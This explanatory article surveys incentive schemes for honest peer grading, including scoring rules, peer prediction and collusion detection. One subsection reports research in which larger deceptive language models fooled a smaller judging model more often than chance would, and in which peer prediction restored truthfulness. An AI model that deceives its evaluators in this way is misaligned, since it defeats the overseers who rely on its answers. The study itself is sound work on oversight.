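When reviewing takes time, p must be larger than √(C/(ασ²)), where C is what a student gives up to do a review, α is the weight of the review grade and σ is the typical error the teacher will accept. In the paper's example, reviews count for a quarter of the grade, the acceptable error is one point out of ten, and an hour spent reviewing could have raised the student's own homework grade by a point. The condition becomes p > √(3x), where x is the length of a review in hours. For five-minute reviews this is 50%, so in a class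 of 100 where each student reviews five submissions, staff must grade at least 13. The share stays at about 13% in larger classes. For reviews of 20 minutes or more, p would have to exceed 100%, so no amount of staff grading would be enough unless the teacher gave reviewing more weight.

The hierarchical scheme keeps the staff's work the same however large the class is. It arranges students in a tree with staff at the top, and each student reviews one submission that the person above also grades. The student's review grade depends on how closely the two scores match. If staff grade accurately, students on the first level should too, and so on down the tree. With five students below each person, four levels could cover a class of 780 while staff grade only five submissions. But an honest student placed below a careless one loses marks.

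The third scheme requires no staff grades. It penalises disagreement with other reviewers but gives credit for variety in the scores, so reviewers no longer gain by giving everyone a 10. The teacher must know how much grades normally vary. If the credit depends on the variety of each student's own scores, a student who receives five similar submissions is at a disadvantage.

| Scheme | What staff must grade | Main weakness |
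|---|---|---|
| PEQA | A few probes, plus regrades | Students may recognise the probes |
| One-level | About 13% in the example | Long reviews need a heavier review grade |
| Hierarchical | A fixed number, such as 5 | Depends on the reviewers above |
| No staff grading | Nothing | Unfair to some honest students |

CrowdGrader introduced the one-level scheme in 2015. Across 93 assignments before that, 24.3% of students gave full marks to everything they reviewed. On 31 assignments where instructors used the scheme, 11.3% did. Instructors checked some of the top grades and confirmed 73.3% of them to within 10%, and the paper concludes that unjustified collusion effectively ceased. That seems too strong, because more than a quarter of the checked grades were off by over 10%. Instructors also chose whether to use the scheme, so their classes may have differed in other ways.

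These three schemes assume that students care only about their own grades. A competitive student would weigh a lower review grade against the benefit of harming a rival.

### Rewarding effort and scoring written reviews

Comparing scores with staff grades can still reward students who don't read the work. If the class average is 8, a student who gives everyone an 8 will usually be close. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* looks for the rule that best separates this student from a careful one. It considers only proper scoring rules, under which students maximize their expected score by reporting their true expectation.

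For a single grade, the best rule only considers whether the student places the work above or below average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the student earns

½ + |true grade − 8| / 16 for the correct side

½ − |true grade − 8| / 16 for the wrong side

and ½ for reporting exactly 8. If the work deserves a 4, a careful reader earns 0.75 and the student who guesses 8 earns 0.5. If the rule subtracted the squared error instead, they would earn 1 and 0.84, so reading would bring a smaller advantage.

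Averaging such scores over a long rubric weakens the incentive again. If careful reading typically settles only one of ten rubric points, averaging cuts the reward for it to about a tenth. The paper recommends letting students choose which point counts.

Written comments are harder to score. If a language model scores a student's review by comparing it with the instructor's, invented comments may raise the score. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the model only to list the points in the instructors' reviews, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and to record whether the student's review agrees with, disagrees with or doesn't mention each one. A proper scoring rule then calculates the score. It treats not mentioning a point as a guess based on how often that point holds in the class, so a student who hasn't read the proof can't expect to gain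 by claiming that the base case is correct.

Lu and colleagues choose the proper scoring rule that best matches instructors' scores. On peer-grading data, it matched those scores better than an earlier proper rule did. The guarantee that the rule is proper depends on how accurately the model classifies whether a comment agrees with the instructor.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does without staff grades altogether. It rewards a report for helping to predict what another reviewer will say. One version pays

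log P(other's report, given this report) − log P(other's report)

Suppose half of all submissions are good, and each of two reviewers judges correctly 80% of the time. If one reviewer finds a submission good, the probability that the other agrees is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Reporting "good" therefore earns a reward of ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the other agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if not, or 0.07 on average. Falsely reporting "poor" would earn −0.21 on average, so honesty is the better choice if the other reviewer is honest.

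But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If the probabilities come from past reports and both reviewers now call everything good, each earns 0.31 every time without reading the submissions. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* cites a proof that, under the original peer-prediction method, always giving the same answer can earn a higher reward than honesty.

Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, point out another weakness of that method, its need for a history of earlier reports. They show that simply rewarding pairs of reviewers for agreeing can make honesty the best choice if all reviewers start with the same beliefs about the work and can't influence one another. In their experiments, reviews were more accurate with this reward than without one. They also cite a 2013 study by Huang and Fu in which people gave more accurate answers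 when told their reward depended on matching other people's answers than when told it depended on matching expert answers.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, offers some protection for unpopular opinions. Reviewers give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. In the earlier example, everyone liked the daring proposal X but expected the others not to. If reviewers predict that 20% will favour X and 60% do, an honest vote for X earns a bonus of ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. The drawbacks, according to Carvalho and colleagues, are that the original version needs many reviewers and everyone must make the extra predictions.

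#### Evaluating language models

People who evaluate advanced AI systems have a similar problem, because they may not be able to check the systems' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, often much smaller model predicts each answer with and without seeing one of the others. An answer scores well if it makes the other answers easier to predict.

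They prove that honest answers form an equilibrium in which every model's expected score is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The predicting model is also rewarded for accuracy, so if everyone always answered "good", it would learn to predict this and those answers would earn nothing. The proof requires the models to share beliefs about which answers are likely, but the result holds approximately without this condition if the group is large and varied.

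Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger than a judging model fooled it so often that its verdicts were less accurate than random guesses. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Training on its scores also reversed most of the loss of truthfulness that the researchers had deliberately caused in an 8-billion-parameter model.

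The proof excludes models in which reviewers coordinate on something irrelevant. In the example with two reviewers, suppose half the submissions are longer than ten pages, and both reviewers agree to call only those good. Their reports then predict each other perfectly, and each report earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, ten times the honest average, even though the reviewers checked only the page count. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* excludes similar schemes from its proofs because students whose work would get low grades would object.

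### Collusion

Giving everybody full marks raises no such objection. In the class of 83 students where the share doing this reached 60%, the rewards for agreement helped the practice spread. A student who honestly gave a 6 when the others gave 10s lost marks for inaccuracy, so initially honest students had a reason to join in. The instructor announced a penalty after the thirteenth assignment. The share then dropped sharply, but it rose again when the penalty proved ineffective.

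Rankings prevent this form of collusion. The CrowdGrader team first built a ranking tool, CrowdRanker, and found it precise, but students "intensely disliked" it, complaining that they couldn't show whether two submissions were nearly equal or far apart. The team then asked for scores but banned ties, which drew even more complaints, and finally allowed ordinary scores. The team doesn't claim that students would dislike every ranking tool.

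Rankings don't stop a small group from favouring its own members. Stelmakh and colleagues' test looks for individuals whose reports help themselves, so it may miss people who help one another. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, propose removing a suspected group's reviews and measuring what changes:

- how many of the group's own papers lose their places
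- how much the average scores of other people's papers rise

They also measure how much reviewers disagree about the group's papers, since inflated scores will differ from honest ones. They then compare the results with those for 200 random groups of the same size.

In the five-student example, suppose B and D agree to give each other a 10. B's average rises to 8.33 and B wins the prize. Without the reviews B and D wrote, A would win by 8 to 7.5, so the prize depends on the pair's own reviews. No other pair loses the prize when its own reviews are removed. But a class of five has only ten possible pairs, so one of them could easily stand out by chance.

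Organisers of a large conference can't test every possible group of reviewers. Rabinovitz and colleagues start with clusters of reviewers who have similar research interests and institutions, then add or remove one person at a time to find the most suspicious group. They tested the method on real scores from the 2,594 submissions to ICLR 2021. Because the reviewers' identities were secret, they assigned identities at random and inserted artificial rings that inflated one another's scores and marked down everyone else. They also tested the three measures, without the search, on a smaller set of reviews from an astronomy trial whose participants had no stake in the outcome (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020, *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*).

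The measures detected most kinds of collusion once a suspected ring had about 20 to 25 members. Finding an unknown ring was harder:

| How the method combines the three measures | Share of the ring it finds | Share of flagged reviewers who are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Flags anyone whom at least one measure picks out | About 80% | Up to about 55% |
| Flags only those whom at least two pick out | About 20% | Over 90% for large rings |

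The broader version flagged about 150 people even when the ring was small. With a ring of ten, at least 140 of them would be innocent. A conference could use such a list to decide whose reviews to examine, but not to punish anyone.

The simulations may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers drew each artificial ring from people with similar profiles, which is what the search looks for. Friends from different fields could be harder to find. The method also needs an honest majority, because if most reviewers collude, their behaviour looks normal. In the class where most students gave full marks to everything, the honest students would have looked anomalous.
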